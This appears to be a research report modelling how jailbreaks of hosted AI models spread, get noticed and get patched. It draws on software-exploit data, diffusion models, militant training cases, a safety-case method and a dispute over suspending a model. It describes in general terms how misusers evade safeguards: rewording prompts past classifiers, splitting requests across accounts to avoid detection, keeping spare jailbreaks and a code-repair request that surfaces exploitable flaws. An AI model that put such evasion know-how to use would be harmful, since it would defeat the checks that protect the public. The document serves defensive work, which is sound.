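After the 18 flaws were disclosed, Bilge and Dumitras recorded between 183 and 85,000 more malicious file variants each day, an increase of up to a hundred thousand times. Part of the increase may come from criminals repackaging the same exploit in many files, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it. They think criminals were widely reusing exploits that had already been shown to work.

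The increase in harm was probably smaller than a hundred thousand times, because the count measures file variants rather than victims, and security software finds files much more easily once its makers know what to look for. Even if the count exaggerated the increase a hundredfold, it would still be very large. Most of the exposure probably comes after publication, as in the earlier illustration of a jailbreak that someone posts on a forum.

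A public exploit spreads faster than a public description because attackers who download it don't have to build their own. In RAND's data, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days once someone had found a usable flaw, and about a tenth of exploits took more than 90 days. DeepStrike, a security company, gives the example of a flaw known as Copy Fail. The software's maker released a patch in April 2026, and on May 1 the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed the flaw as under attack, days after a public exploit appeared.

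Attackers also seem to be getting faster. Bilge and Dumitras found that 42 percent of the flaws whose first attacks they tracked were attacked within 30 days of disclosure. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites newer figures from the security company VulnCheck. Of the flaws known to have been attacked in 2025, 29 percent had evidence of attacks on or before the day they were officially published, up from 23.6 percent in 2024.

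The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, and some of the recent rise could come from better detection. The VulnCheck figures also don't measure how fast criminals react to an announcement, because attacks before publication include zero-days. According to DeepStrike, Google's count of zero-days in active use rose over the same period, from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025. Whether the attackers were quick or already knew about the flaw makes little difference to users of an affected product, because prompt patching would not have protected them on the first day in either case.

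### How slowly people install patches

Software makers take an average of 15 days to release a fix after attackers start using a flaw, according to Google Project Zero figures quoted by Bright Defense. Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* reports that half of the critical network-related flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws are still unpatched 55 days after a fix comes out. Organisations delay patching because they have to test each fix and shut systems down to install it. Some industrial equipment can't be patched without disrupting operations.

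Suppose that 1,000 machines have a flaw, and that their owners patch half of the remaining machines every 55 days. The exposure after the fix comes out, in machine-days, is:

1,000 × 55 / ln 2 ≈ 79,000

That is the same exposure as if every machine had stayed open to attack for 79 days and then been patched all at once. The real figure is probably higher, because some owners take a very long time to install a patch and others never do. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the maker no longer maintains the product, because no patch will ever come.

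In Bilge and Dumitras's timeline, a software flaw stops being a threat only once users have finished installing the patch, which may be long after the maker releases it.

### What changes when the developer hosts the model

A hosted AI model has no such delay, because a central patch reaches every user at once. The last column below is an inference from how each kind of protection works.

| Case | What restarted or prolonged the harm | Nearest equivalent for a hosted model |
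|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine, 1995 | New supply: producers found other sources of ingredients | Banned users open new accounts |
| State limits on cold medicines | New supply: the drug came from elsewhere | Users move to another company's model |
| Hyundai and Kia thefts | New knowledge, then slow repair | A public recipe, but no slow installation |
| Public software flaws | New knowledge, then slow repair | A public recipe, but no slow installation |

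Central patching makes it safer to tell the public about a flaw. The surge in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras measured did so much damage because many computers were still vulnerable when criminals learned how to attack them. An AI developer can wait to describe a flaw publicly until its patch is working everywhere. The description might still help someone attack another company's model, so the developer would need to warn its competitors first.

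A failed jailbreak also does less harm than a failed car theft and is more useful to defenders. A thief who tries to steal an upgraded car may break a window and get away unidentified, while trying a patched jailbreak damages nothing and can reveal an account whose owner has the recipe. But a thief may give up on Hyundais after a few failures, whereas a jailbreaker can try the next method in seconds, so the deterrence that seems to have protected many unrepaired cars would probably be much weaker against jailbreakers.

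RAND's lifetimes for software flaws overstate how long jailbreaks last. Companies now replace their leading models within months, and a new model may resist an old jailbreak even if the developer never knew about it. Ablon and Bogart found that software makers also sometimes remove a flaw when they rewrite code for other reasons. They call such flaws quasi-alive because attackers can still use them against older versions. On a hosted model, a jailbreak of this kind stops working entirely once the developer withdraws the old version.

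The rate of rediscovery is harder to apply to jailbreaks. An outsider found only about one in eighteen of the secret software flaws within a year, but finding those flaws took specialist skill. Far more people can experiment with a chatbot in ordinary language, so two of them should find the same jailbreak more often. However, if models have many different weaknesses, each jailbreaker might find a different one. Each jailbreak would then stay secret for longer, but patching one would do little to stop a skilled attacker.

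The main disadvantage of a hosted model is that close variants of a patched jailbreak may still work. A software patch usually corrects a particular mistake in the code, so the old exploit stops working on every patched machine. Developers often patch a jailbreak by training the model or a classifier to recognise a kind of request, and a user may get past this by rewording the request, as Shen and colleagues found. Detectors also become less effective without regular retraining.

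In this respect, jailbreaks are more like the methamphetamine ingredients than like software flaws. Each law controlled certain products, and producers switched to similar ones it left out. Finding a new supplier took them months, whereas rewording a prompt takes minutes. Fast patches therefore help an AI developer most when each one covers the whole family of related jailbreaks, including versions nobody has tried yet.

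## A model of spread, detection and repair

How much a patch achieves depends on how many people can already use the jailbreak when the patch takes effect. Formulas for the spread of products and information can show how that number grows. Nobody has measured how fast jailbreaks pass between people who would misuse them, so all the rates in the calculations below are illustrative. The results show which quantities matter most, but they don't predict how long any particular safeguard will last.

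### How a recipe spreads

The marketing scholar Frank Bass introduced a simple model of spread in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He assumed that when someone first buys a product depends on how many people have already bought it. The model gave good predictions of the size and timing of peak sales when he applied it to past sales of eleven kinds of durable goods.

For a jailbreak, let *F*(*t*) be the share of would-be misusers who know a recipe *t* months after someone finds it. A person who doesn't know the recipe can learn it from public sources, such as a forum, at a rate *p*. The person can also learn it from people who already know it, at a rate *q* × *F*, which rises as more of them do. Only the remaining share, 1 − *F*, can still learn it, so the rate of spread is:

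d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

At first almost everyone who learns the recipe gets it from a public source. Later most people learn it from each other, and the spread speeds up until few people are left to tell. If nobody knows the recipe at the start, the solution is:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

For ordinary consumer products, *p* is typically about 0.03 a year and *q* about 0.38 a year. A jailbreak recipe costs nothing to copy, so it should spread much faster. Suppose a recipe on open forums has a *p* of 0.01 and a *q* of 0.4 per month, which makes word of mouth about twelve times as fast as for a typical product. Suppose a recipe shared only between trusted contacts has a *p* of 0.001 and a *q* of 0.2 per month. Its *p* covers leaks and people who find the same jailbreak on their own.

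Without a patch, the public recipe would reach a tenth of would-be misusers in about four months and half in nine. The private recipe would take about 16 months to reach a tenth and 26 to reach half. By effective lifespan alone, the safeguard lasts about three times as long against the private recipe.

### Exposure from public and private recipes

Exposure is the area under the curve of *F* up to the time *T* when the patch takes effect. Bruce Schneier used the same idea for software flaws in Crypto-Gram (2001), his security newsletter. He drew a graph of danger against time and called the area under it the "window of exposure", which defenders should make as small as possible. For the Bass model the area has an exact formula:

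Exposure = *T* − (1/*q*) ln[(1 + *q*/*p*) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p*+*q*)*T*))]

An exposure of 0.43 months is equivalent to every would-be misuser having the recipe for about 13 days. The last column of the table gives exposure in person-days for 1,000 would-be misusers, the number used in the earlier illustration.

| Recipe | Patch takes effect after | Share who know it by then | Exposure in months | Person-days |
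|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1 month | 1.2% | 0.006 | About 170 |
| Public | 6 months | 21% | 0.43 | About 12,900 |
| Private | 18 months | 15% | 0.74 | About 22,200 |

The private recipe spreads more slowly than the public one that the developer patches after a month, but it causes about 130 times as much exposure. This is only because the developer takes so long to notice it. If the developer patched both recipes after six months, the private one would cause an exposure of 0.03, compared with 0.43 for the public one.

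Three-quarters of the private recipe's exposure comes in the last six of its 18 months, so a developer that patched it after a year would avoid most of the harm. But to keep exposure as low as it is for the public recipe when that is patched after a month, the developer would need to patch the private one within about three months, when only 0.4 percent of would-be misusers know it.

These results depend heavily on *q*. With a *q* of 0.1, the private recipe's exposure after 18 months would be 0.32, and with a *q* of 0.3 it would be 1.80. The Bass model also treats everyone as equally likely to meet everyone else, which is wrong for a secret, because a recipe that stays inside one network can't reach people outside it. If the network includes only a tenth of would-be misusers, the exposure falls from 0.74 to about 0.07. That is well below the exposure of a public recipe left unpatched for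 six months, but still about 13 times that of one patched after a month.

A leak can even reduce total exposure. Suppose someone posts the private recipe on a forum after a year, it then spreads at the public rate, and the developer patches it a month later. The extra month adds 0.06 to the 0.19 already built up, for a total of 0.25. That is about a third of what the exposure would have been if the recipe had stayed secret for 18 months.

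Some evidence from software suggests that a short, widely publicized episode can do about as much harm as a long, quiet one. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws whose finders told everyone at once with flaws whose finders told the software maker or security companies first. Immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham explain in an LSE Business Review article that the attacks also ended sooner, which suggests that publicity pushed defenders to act.

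Their comparison differs from the table's in two ways. The software makers knew about the flaws in both groups, while nobody tells the developer about a private jailbreak. Each firm also had to protect its own computers, so publicity should end an episode much faster on a hosted AI model than it did for them.

### What the developer's logs change

One objection to the 18-month example is that even if a group keeps a recipe off the forums, using it on a hosted model sends every request through the developer's systems. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, recommends logging how people use an AI system. With these logs, the developer can see activity across users and sessions in one place and reconstruct misuse later.

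This objection is stronger than it may seem. Suppose each person-day of use gives the developer the same small chance, *h*, of noticing the jailbreak. The chance that it remains unnoticed after *X* person-days is then e^(−*hX*), and the average exposure before the developer notices is 1/*h* person-days, however fast the jailbreak spreads.

If *h* is 1 in 5,000, for example, the developer will notice the recipe after an average of 5,000 person-days of exposure, whether it is public or private. Among 1,000 would-be misusers, the public recipe would reach that total in a little over four months and the private one in just under twelve. By the time each reached it, 10 percent of the group would know the public recipe and 4 percent the private one, so the private recipe would do less damage while the developer worked on a patch. The private recipe would have only about a 1 percent chance of going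 unnoticed for 18 months.

Slow, private spread is therefore more dangerous only if private users are harder to notice for the same amount of use. They probably sometimes are. Boko Haram's AI units reportedly split their requests across several accounts and companies, and a group with outside trainers can learn what attracts attention. If such precautions cut *h* to 1 in 50,000, the chance of going unnoticed for 18 months would rise from 1 percent to 64 percent.

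A constant *h* is also too optimistic for some recipes. A classifier that misses a jailbreak once will probably miss copies of it too, so the developer may be no more likely to notice it as use grows. The jailbreak could then survive until somebody leaks it or a tester finds it independently. The public recipe is just as hard to detect in the logs, but the developer can read about it on a forum.

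Once the developer has an example of the jailbreak, it can search old logs for earlier uses, count the accounts involved each month and see how quickly the number grew. It could then estimate *p* and *q* from real behaviour, although one person may have several accounts and one account may serve a whole unit. This method doesn't work for open-weight models. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* points out that companies can report broad patterns of misuse without staff reading individual users' data, so developers could share these estimates while protecting privacy.

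### How fast emissaries could reach a network

The Bass model suits a recipe that passes between individuals. It suits a training visit less well, because a visit can give a whole organisation access at once. For training visits, it makes more sense to count organisations rather than individuals.

Suppose that a central group has ten affiliates, and that emissaries visit each untrained affiliate at a rate of 0.1 a month. An affiliate then waits ten months on average for its visit. The expected share that has had one after *t* months is:

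1 − e^(−0.1*t*)

This is the Bass model with *q* set to zero, because the affiliates learn only from the central group. The share reaches half after ln 2 / 0.1 months, or about seven months.

The last affiliate takes much longer. While all ten are waiting, the emissaries make one visit a month on average. When five are waiting, the average gap between visits is two months, and when only one is left it is ten. The average time until all ten have had a visit is the sum of these gaps:

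(1/0.1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 months

A government that learned of the programme after seven months might therefore still be able to warn or protect half of the places emissaries planned to visit. But it couldn't assume that a group with no training in the first year would never get any.

The figure of 29 months assumes that visits happen independently and at random. An organised central group could send one team to a different affiliate every month and reach them all in ten months. War and border controls would disrupt that schedule, so a real network may take between ten and 29 months, or may never reach its most isolated affiliates.

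Trained affiliates can also teach others, in which case stopping the original trainers would no longer stop the spread. If each trained affiliate visits each untrained one an average of 0.02 times a month, in addition to the central group's visits, the average time to reach all ten falls from 29 months to about 14. Each affiliate teaches at a fifth of the central group's rate, but nine of them are teaching by the time only one remains untrained.

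ISIS's training of Boko Haram commanders from around 2023 is the only well-described case, and one case isn't enough to establish a visiting rate. According to ASIS International, Juelich thought it likely that other affiliates had received similar training, but she did not estimate how many or how quickly. The number of affiliates is also a poor guide to how many people gain access, because one visit to a unit that answers questions for hundreds of fighters could matter more than visits to several small cells.

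After a patch, the central group wouldn't need to repeat the 29 months of visits, because it already has contacts in each trained affiliate and can message them a new recipe. The first round of training is slow because people have to travel and win trust, but later updates could take days.

### When skill survives the patch

The calculations so far end when the developer patches a recipe. A skilled jailbreaker will start looking for another, so the safeguard alternates between periods when it holds and periods when it doesn't. If *A* is the average time to find a working jailbreak and *B* is the average time for the developer to detect and fix it, the share of time in which the safeguard holds is:

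*A* / (*A* + *B*)

Suppose the jailbreaker needs 60 days to find each new jailbreak, and the developer needs 20 days to detect and fix it. The safeguard holds for 60 days out of every 80, or 75 percent of the time. If the jailbreaker gets better and needs only 20 days, the safeguard holds for 20 days out of every 40, or 50 percent of the time. The share of time with a working jailbreak doubles from 25 to 50 percent, even though the developer is as fast as before.

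To get back to 75 percent, the developer would have to cut its own time from 20 days to just under seven. A patch that covers a whole family of related jailbreaks would also help, because it would raise *A* by making the next one harder to find. A narrow patch may lower *A*, since the jailbreaker might only need to reword the old jailbreak.

The formula also assumes the jailbreaker stops looking while the current jailbreak works, but a careful one would keep looking and save a spare. Suppose the chance of finding a new jailbreak is the same every day, the jailbreaker keeps at most one spare, and the developer can't detect the spare until someone uses it. If the average search takes 60 days, the protected share falls from 75 percent to 68 percent. If it takes 20 days, the share falls from 50 percent to 27 percent, because the jailbreaker will usually have a replacement ready when the patch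 arrives.

The later people who depend on this jailbreaker receive each new recipe, the longer they go without one that works. If *A* and *B* are both 20 days and there is no spare, a pupil who receives each recipe five days after its discovery has no working jailbreak for 25 of every 40 days, or 62.5 percent of the time. Someone who waits for recipes to appear on public websites that collect them would often be too late. In the prompts that Shen and colleagues studied, recipes took 23 days on average to reach those sites from Reddit or Discord, which is longer than the 20 days a recipe lasts in this example.

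An average over all users would hide these differences, and it would be especially misleading if the expert's pupils were the people most likely to cause serious harm.

*A* is measured in calendar days, not hours of work, and it could fall to nearly zero if several experts search and share what they find. This is one reason the figures of 60 and 20 days are only examples.

### Clymer and colleagues' safety case

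None of these formulas covers what people do with a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues address this in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. They estimate harm from the effort testers need to get past a safeguard.

Experts first write a set of requests that represents the help a dangerous project would need. Members of a red team then try to get useful answers to these requests, in any order. Each tester's results form an effort curve, which shows how many requests they have fulfilled after a given amount of time spent getting past the safeguards.

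Closing testers' accounts would interrupt their search for jailbreaks, so the developer keeps the accounts open and adds time to the testers' scores whenever they would have lost one. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them into a smooth trend.

Whether the extra effort prevents harm depends on how long people are willing to spend. The expected annual harm is:

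*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after spending time *t*, and is unrelated to the *p* in the Bass model. *f*(*t*) describes how attempts are distributed by the time people spend on them. The uplift from a protected AI model is *R* with that model available minus *R* with no AI model.

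As an example of how the integral works, suppose 100 people each attempt a harmful project and safeguards triple the time any AI-assisted work takes. All the figures are again illustrative.

| Time the person will spend | Number of people | Chance of success without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 25 | 2% | 10% | 2% |
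| 12 months | 5 | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Expected successes | | 1.0 | 5.4 | 1.1 |

The safeguards cut the expected successes added by AI from 4.4 to 0.1. They do this by slowing the work, so the 95 of the 100 people who give up within three months get no further than they would have without AI. The remaining danger comes from the five who persist for a year and can still succeed.

People who have a recipe that gets past all the safeguards belong in the "unprotected" column. If *F* is the share of people who have the recipe throughout their attempt, the expected number of successes is 1.1 + 4.3*F*. When *F* is 20 percent, the expected number is 1.96, and the uplift rises almost tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.96. Both figures would be lower if the developer patched the recipe partway through the attempts, since most of the harm depends on months of work.

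Clymer and colleagues plan for this deterioration by having their hypothetical developer test the safeguards before release and keep testing them afterwards. If the estimated risk is heading above the maximum acceptable level, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer would need to notice a rising risk and reduce it. A month is soon enough in their example simulation, where the risk takes three months to reach the maximum.

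That simulation is pessimistic about spread, since every novice in it can use the jailbreak from the first day. In the private example above, hardly anyone would have the jailbreak after three months, so the risk would rise much more slowly. But the simulation's comparison of one month with three is useful only if the developer notices the jailbreak in time. A developer that took 18 months to notice would far exceed the one-month limit, even if its engineers could write the patch in an afternoon.

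*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AISI's summary of the work, suggests keeping the risk estimate current through continuous testing or cash rewards for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues also let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. These measures should work well for recipes that are public or for sale. They would detect a recipe shared only between trainers and commanders if a tester happened to find the same one, or if someone in the group sold it.

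The harm calculation also makes some assumptions that organised groups would break. Clymer and colleagues treat attempts as independent, but members of one group share jailbreaks and learn from each other's mistakes. Their simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. They acknowledge that some assumptions behind their uplift estimate are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. Cautious values could account for a network of ten affiliates if the developer knew the network existed.

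*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, and in seven of them AI increases the total risk. The increase comes from changes in the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack, with no clear main cause. A widely shared jailbreak could likewise raise *a* and *D* as well as *p*(*t*). The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and the same caution applies to the numbers here.

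If the 24-hour retraining in Clymer and colleagues' plan cut *B* to one day, the safeguard would hold 95 percent of the time even against someone who needed only 20 days to find each jailbreak. But *B* begins when someone first uses the jailbreak, and the 24 hours begin only when the developer becomes aware of it. With a private recipe, nearly all of *B* could pass before then.

They also propose a way to test patches. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions of it and gives each one to a different tester. The developer can then see how well a patch works against a range of similar attacks without waiting for testers to find them by chance. The same trials could also measure how long testers need to recover after a patch, which would replace the guesses for *A* with data.

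### Where the comparison with militants breaks down

Much of the evidence on how dangerous know-how spreads comes from groups that taught each other to use weapons. This evidence is probably a reasonable guide to how often emissaries can visit, because a jailbreak instructor needs the same introductions and safe places to stay as a bomb-making instructor. It is a much poorer guide to *p*, *q* and *A*, because jailbreaks differ from weapons skills in how people copy them, how quickly learners find out whether an attempt worked, how often the target changes and how defenders repair it.

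People can copy both jailbreak recipes and bomb-making manuals exactly, but someone with a manual still has to build the bomb, while someone with a jailbreak recipe can use it immediately. In an analysis cited by DW, Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot saw extremists share prompts and links to chatbot conversations, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. The values of *p* and *q* should therefore be far higher for a jailbreak recipe than for a weapons skill.

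However, exact copies stop working sooner than the ideas behind them. When Timm and colleagues assembled jailbreaks to compare four companies' models, they adapted most of the published ones instead of copying them, because developers patch their models against exact texts that circulate widely. They found that a method still works when someone builds a new version around it. Their collection of methods allowed more than 100 million combinations, far more than a developer could block one by one. Someone who understands a method can keep producing new recipes, which makes that understanding closer to the skills that militants taught in person. Software that combines methods automatically may replace some of this skill, but its users would then depend on whoever updates it.

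A jailbreaker also finds out within seconds whether the AI model has refused, while the IRA's engineers needed years to learn from their failed mortars. Fast, safe feedback should make *A* much shorter for jailbreaks than for any weapon, unless jailbreakers lose their accounts over failed attempts.

The feedback covers only part of what a misuser needs to know. A refusal is easy to recognise, but a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one. Clymer and colleagues considered penalising testers heavily for each incorrect answer they submitted, because a real novice would lose time by acting on bad information. They judged this the most realistic test but left the penalty out to be cautious, which makes the testers' task easier. Someone who has got past the safeguards may still have to test the advice by trial and error, as Boko Haram's motorcycle riders did.

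AI models also change much faster than most targets of militant attacks. *JailMeter* (2026) describes new tests of 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. The methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, and some did much worse than their inventors had reported. Smaller models also sometimes resisted better than larger ones, because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions well enough to give a harmful answer. Because the tests used known methods, they are better evidence that old methods become less effective than that skilled people can no longer find new ones.

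Militants also faced changing defences, as Hizballah did when its enemies learned to jam its detonators, but they usually had months or years to respond. Faster change shifts value from any one recipe to a teacher who can replace it. The comparison with militants may become more accurate in this respect over time. If recipes stop working within days, a group that wants reliable access will need its own skilled members or regular contact with a skilled outsider, much as earlier groups did for weapons.

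The greatest difference is that AI safeguards can be repaired centrally. No authority could protect every possible target of a new bomb overnight, but an AI developer can protect all its hosted models roughly that quickly, and it may need very little information to start. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested ways to block new jailbreaks from only a few examples. The two most efficient methods cut the success rate of further attempts by a factor of more than 15 after seeing one example of each type. All the methods also reduced the success of variants unlike the examples, and all worked better with more examples.

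Those experiments used jailbreaks and models from 2024, and the researchers supplied the examples, whereas a real developer has to find its own. If a recipe is public, the developer gets an example almost immediately and can release a patch while *F* is still close to zero. A disciplined group that shares its recipe only through trusted instructors can keep it from the developer, perhaps for months, unless the developer recognises the group's requests in its logs.

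## Which jailbreaks to fix first, and what a fix cannot reach

A developer may know of more jailbreaks than its engineers can fix at once, so it needs a way to rank them. Governments need one too, because they may have to decide whether a new jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model from public use. The US government faced that decision over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, when no agreed standard existed.

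### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the model's release. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

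According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of program files and fix any flaws. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and an attacker can then exploit that flaw.

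Anthropic accepted that the technique got past a safeguard but argued that it gave attackers nothing new. The Amazon researchers' report included one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies could hardly release new models. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

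Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had a popular product offline. It reports that researchers at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That gives Anthropic's account some support, but it doesn't settle whether the order was reasonable when the government issued it. An official who sees a working bypass three days after a release can't know straight away how much else the same method unlocks. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained its new classifier.

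### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up | Attackers could do the same with tools they already have |
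| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

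Wrong answers reduce the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out a few useful results from many bad ones still needs the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The think tank CNAS (2026) gives an extreme example of breadth from ChatGPT's early days, a prompt called "Do Anything Now" that users could add to almost any forbidden question to get an answer.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, and the assessor can raise it, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to patch, if other open flaws make it more dangerous, or if a single output is dangerous enough to need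 its own response.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In two of its three examples, someone uses a jailbroken model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool can, so the jailbreak is serious. In the third, someone does the same with a present-day model, but every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated level 0. A developer using the scale would have to rescore old jailbreaks as other tools improve.

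If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 suspension would also get a zero for capability gain and finish at level 0. That may well be correct. But Anthropic wrote the scale just after losing access to its market over this jailbreak, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as similar to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. According to Ferreira, it grades capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Someone who used only these three would give a secret jailbreak the same score as a well-known one with the same effects.

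A severity score should arguably leave out publicity, which can change overnight, while what a jailbreak unlocks changes more slowly. Software security already uses one system, CVSS, to rate how bad a flaw is and another, EPSS, to estimate how likely attackers are to exploit it in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to both for lessons. But EPSS relies on records of many past attacks, and nobody has comparable records for jailbreaks that people teach in private.

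### How a taught jailbreak would score

Suppose militant trainers spend months finding a universal jailbreak and then teach it to 200 people in closed sessions. A year later, an honest tester finds the same jailbreak after months of work and reports it confidentially to the developer, who searches the forums and finds no mention of it. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer would score the jailbreak zero for discoverability, because it took months to find and a trusted tester is keeping it quiet.

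The draft defines discoverability as how easily a "threat actor" can obtain the technique. Anyone who knows one of the trainers can obtain it very easily, so the definition would cover private teaching if the assessor knew about it. But the assessor can only see what people post. Security companies such as ZeroFox watch the deep and dark web for talk of jailbreaks, which helps find sellers who need customers but not a training session in a camp.

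Adding the scores makes this worse. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public trick that anyone can use for one trivial purpose might score 1 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 4 for ease and 4 for discoverability, a total of 9. A powerful universal jailbreak that takes skill to use and appears to be secret might score 4, 4, 1 and 0, which is also 9. An assessor could raise the level of the second one, but would first have to suspect that the total was misleading.

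The capability gain score could also be too low when several companies have the same weakness. Anthropic measures the gain against everything an attacker can already use, including other companies' models. If two equally capable models both have an open jailbreak for the same task, each company could cite the other's model and score its own jailbreak as zero. Neither would have much reason to fix its model first, even though fixing both would deny attackers that help. An assessor can avoid this by treating a jailbreak that works on several models as a single flaw and asking what attackers could still do if every company fixed it.

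### An order of repair

A developer with one repair team could rank its open jailbreaks by the harm that each day of delay allows, divided by the number of days the repair takes:

priority = (*U* × *B* × *N*) / *τ*

*U* is the uplift for each user on a typical task, and *B* is the number of dangerous tasks the jailbreak unlocks. *N* is the number of would-be misusers who can use it during the repair, including those the developer can't see. *τ* is the repair time in days. We divide by *τ* because of a standard result in scheduling. If a team does jobs one at a time, and each unfinished job does a fixed amount of harm per day, total harm is lowest when the team starts with the jobs that have the highest daily harm divided by repair time.

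All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Jailbreak | *U* | *B* | Misusers the developer can see | *τ* | Priority | Priority with 20 hidden misusers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public trick for a minor task | 1 | 1 | 500 | 2 | 250 | 260 |
| Public recipe for one serious task | 10 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 200 | 240 |
| Universal jailbreak that a tester reported | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 400 |

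The universal jailbreak ranks last if the developer counts only the people it can see, but adding the same 20 hidden misusers to every row moves it to first. Thirteen would be enough, and one of Boko Haram's AI units could supply that many. The developer therefore mostly needs to avoid assuming that there are no hidden misusers, and doesn't need a good estimate of how many there are.

How easily a jailbreak can be copied affects *N*, because people keep learning it while engineers work on a fix. A text that anyone can paste will gain users faster than a method that needs adjusting for every request. This growth also means the daily cost isn't constant, so a developer should review the order of fixes every few days.

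The formula ranks slow repairs lower, whereas Anthropic lets an assessor raise the severity of a jailbreak that has no quick fix. The two approaches are compatible if the developer also uses stopgaps, such as blocking the exact text it has seen or switching off a feature within hours, and then schedules the full repair. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic plans to start such preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

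Several clues can improve the guess about hidden users. Old logs may contain the same kind of request from accounts that seem connected. People have had more time to find and teach a flaw that has existed for a year than one that arrived with last week's model. A jailbreak is also more likely to have hidden users if the techniques behind it are public, since Timm and colleagues built hundreds of working jailbreaks mainly by combining published techniques. If two testers who have never met report the same jailbreak within a month, others have probably found it too.

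Overlap between testers also gives a rough count of the jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Suppose a company's testers find 20 jailbreaks, outsiders report 15, and three are on both lists. The outsiders have found 15 percent of the testers' jailbreaks, so they have probably found about 15 percent of all that exist:

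20 × 15 / 3 = 100

The two lists contain 32 different jailbreaks, which leaves about 68 unknown. The real number is probably higher, because jailbreaks that are easy to find tend to appear on both lists. A company that gets a result like this should expect little from fixing jailbreaks one at a time.

### Single recipes and whole families

*Rapid Response*, a 2024 study by Peng and colleagues, tested ways to block jailbreaks using only a few examples. An AI model generated many similar jailbreaks, and the study compared five defences that used them. The best was a classifier retrained to recognise the generated examples. With one original example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of further attacks of those kinds to less than 1/240 of what it had been, and that of variants unlike the examples to less than 1/15.

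An attack that used to work half the time would work about once in 480 tries after the larger reduction, but about once in 30 after the smaller one. A patient person with a spare account could easily make 30 tries. But repeated failures give the developer more chances to notice the attack, so the smaller reduction is still worth having.

Later results have been mixed. Anthropic's new Fable 5 classifier stops nearly every use of the reported technique, but this is weaker evidence that it stops similar techniques. Piet and colleagues' retrained detector missed most attempts of two unfamiliar kinds, and the UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had blocked on GPT-5.6. These methods seem to work well against jailbreaks that closely resemble a known one and poorly against new kinds.

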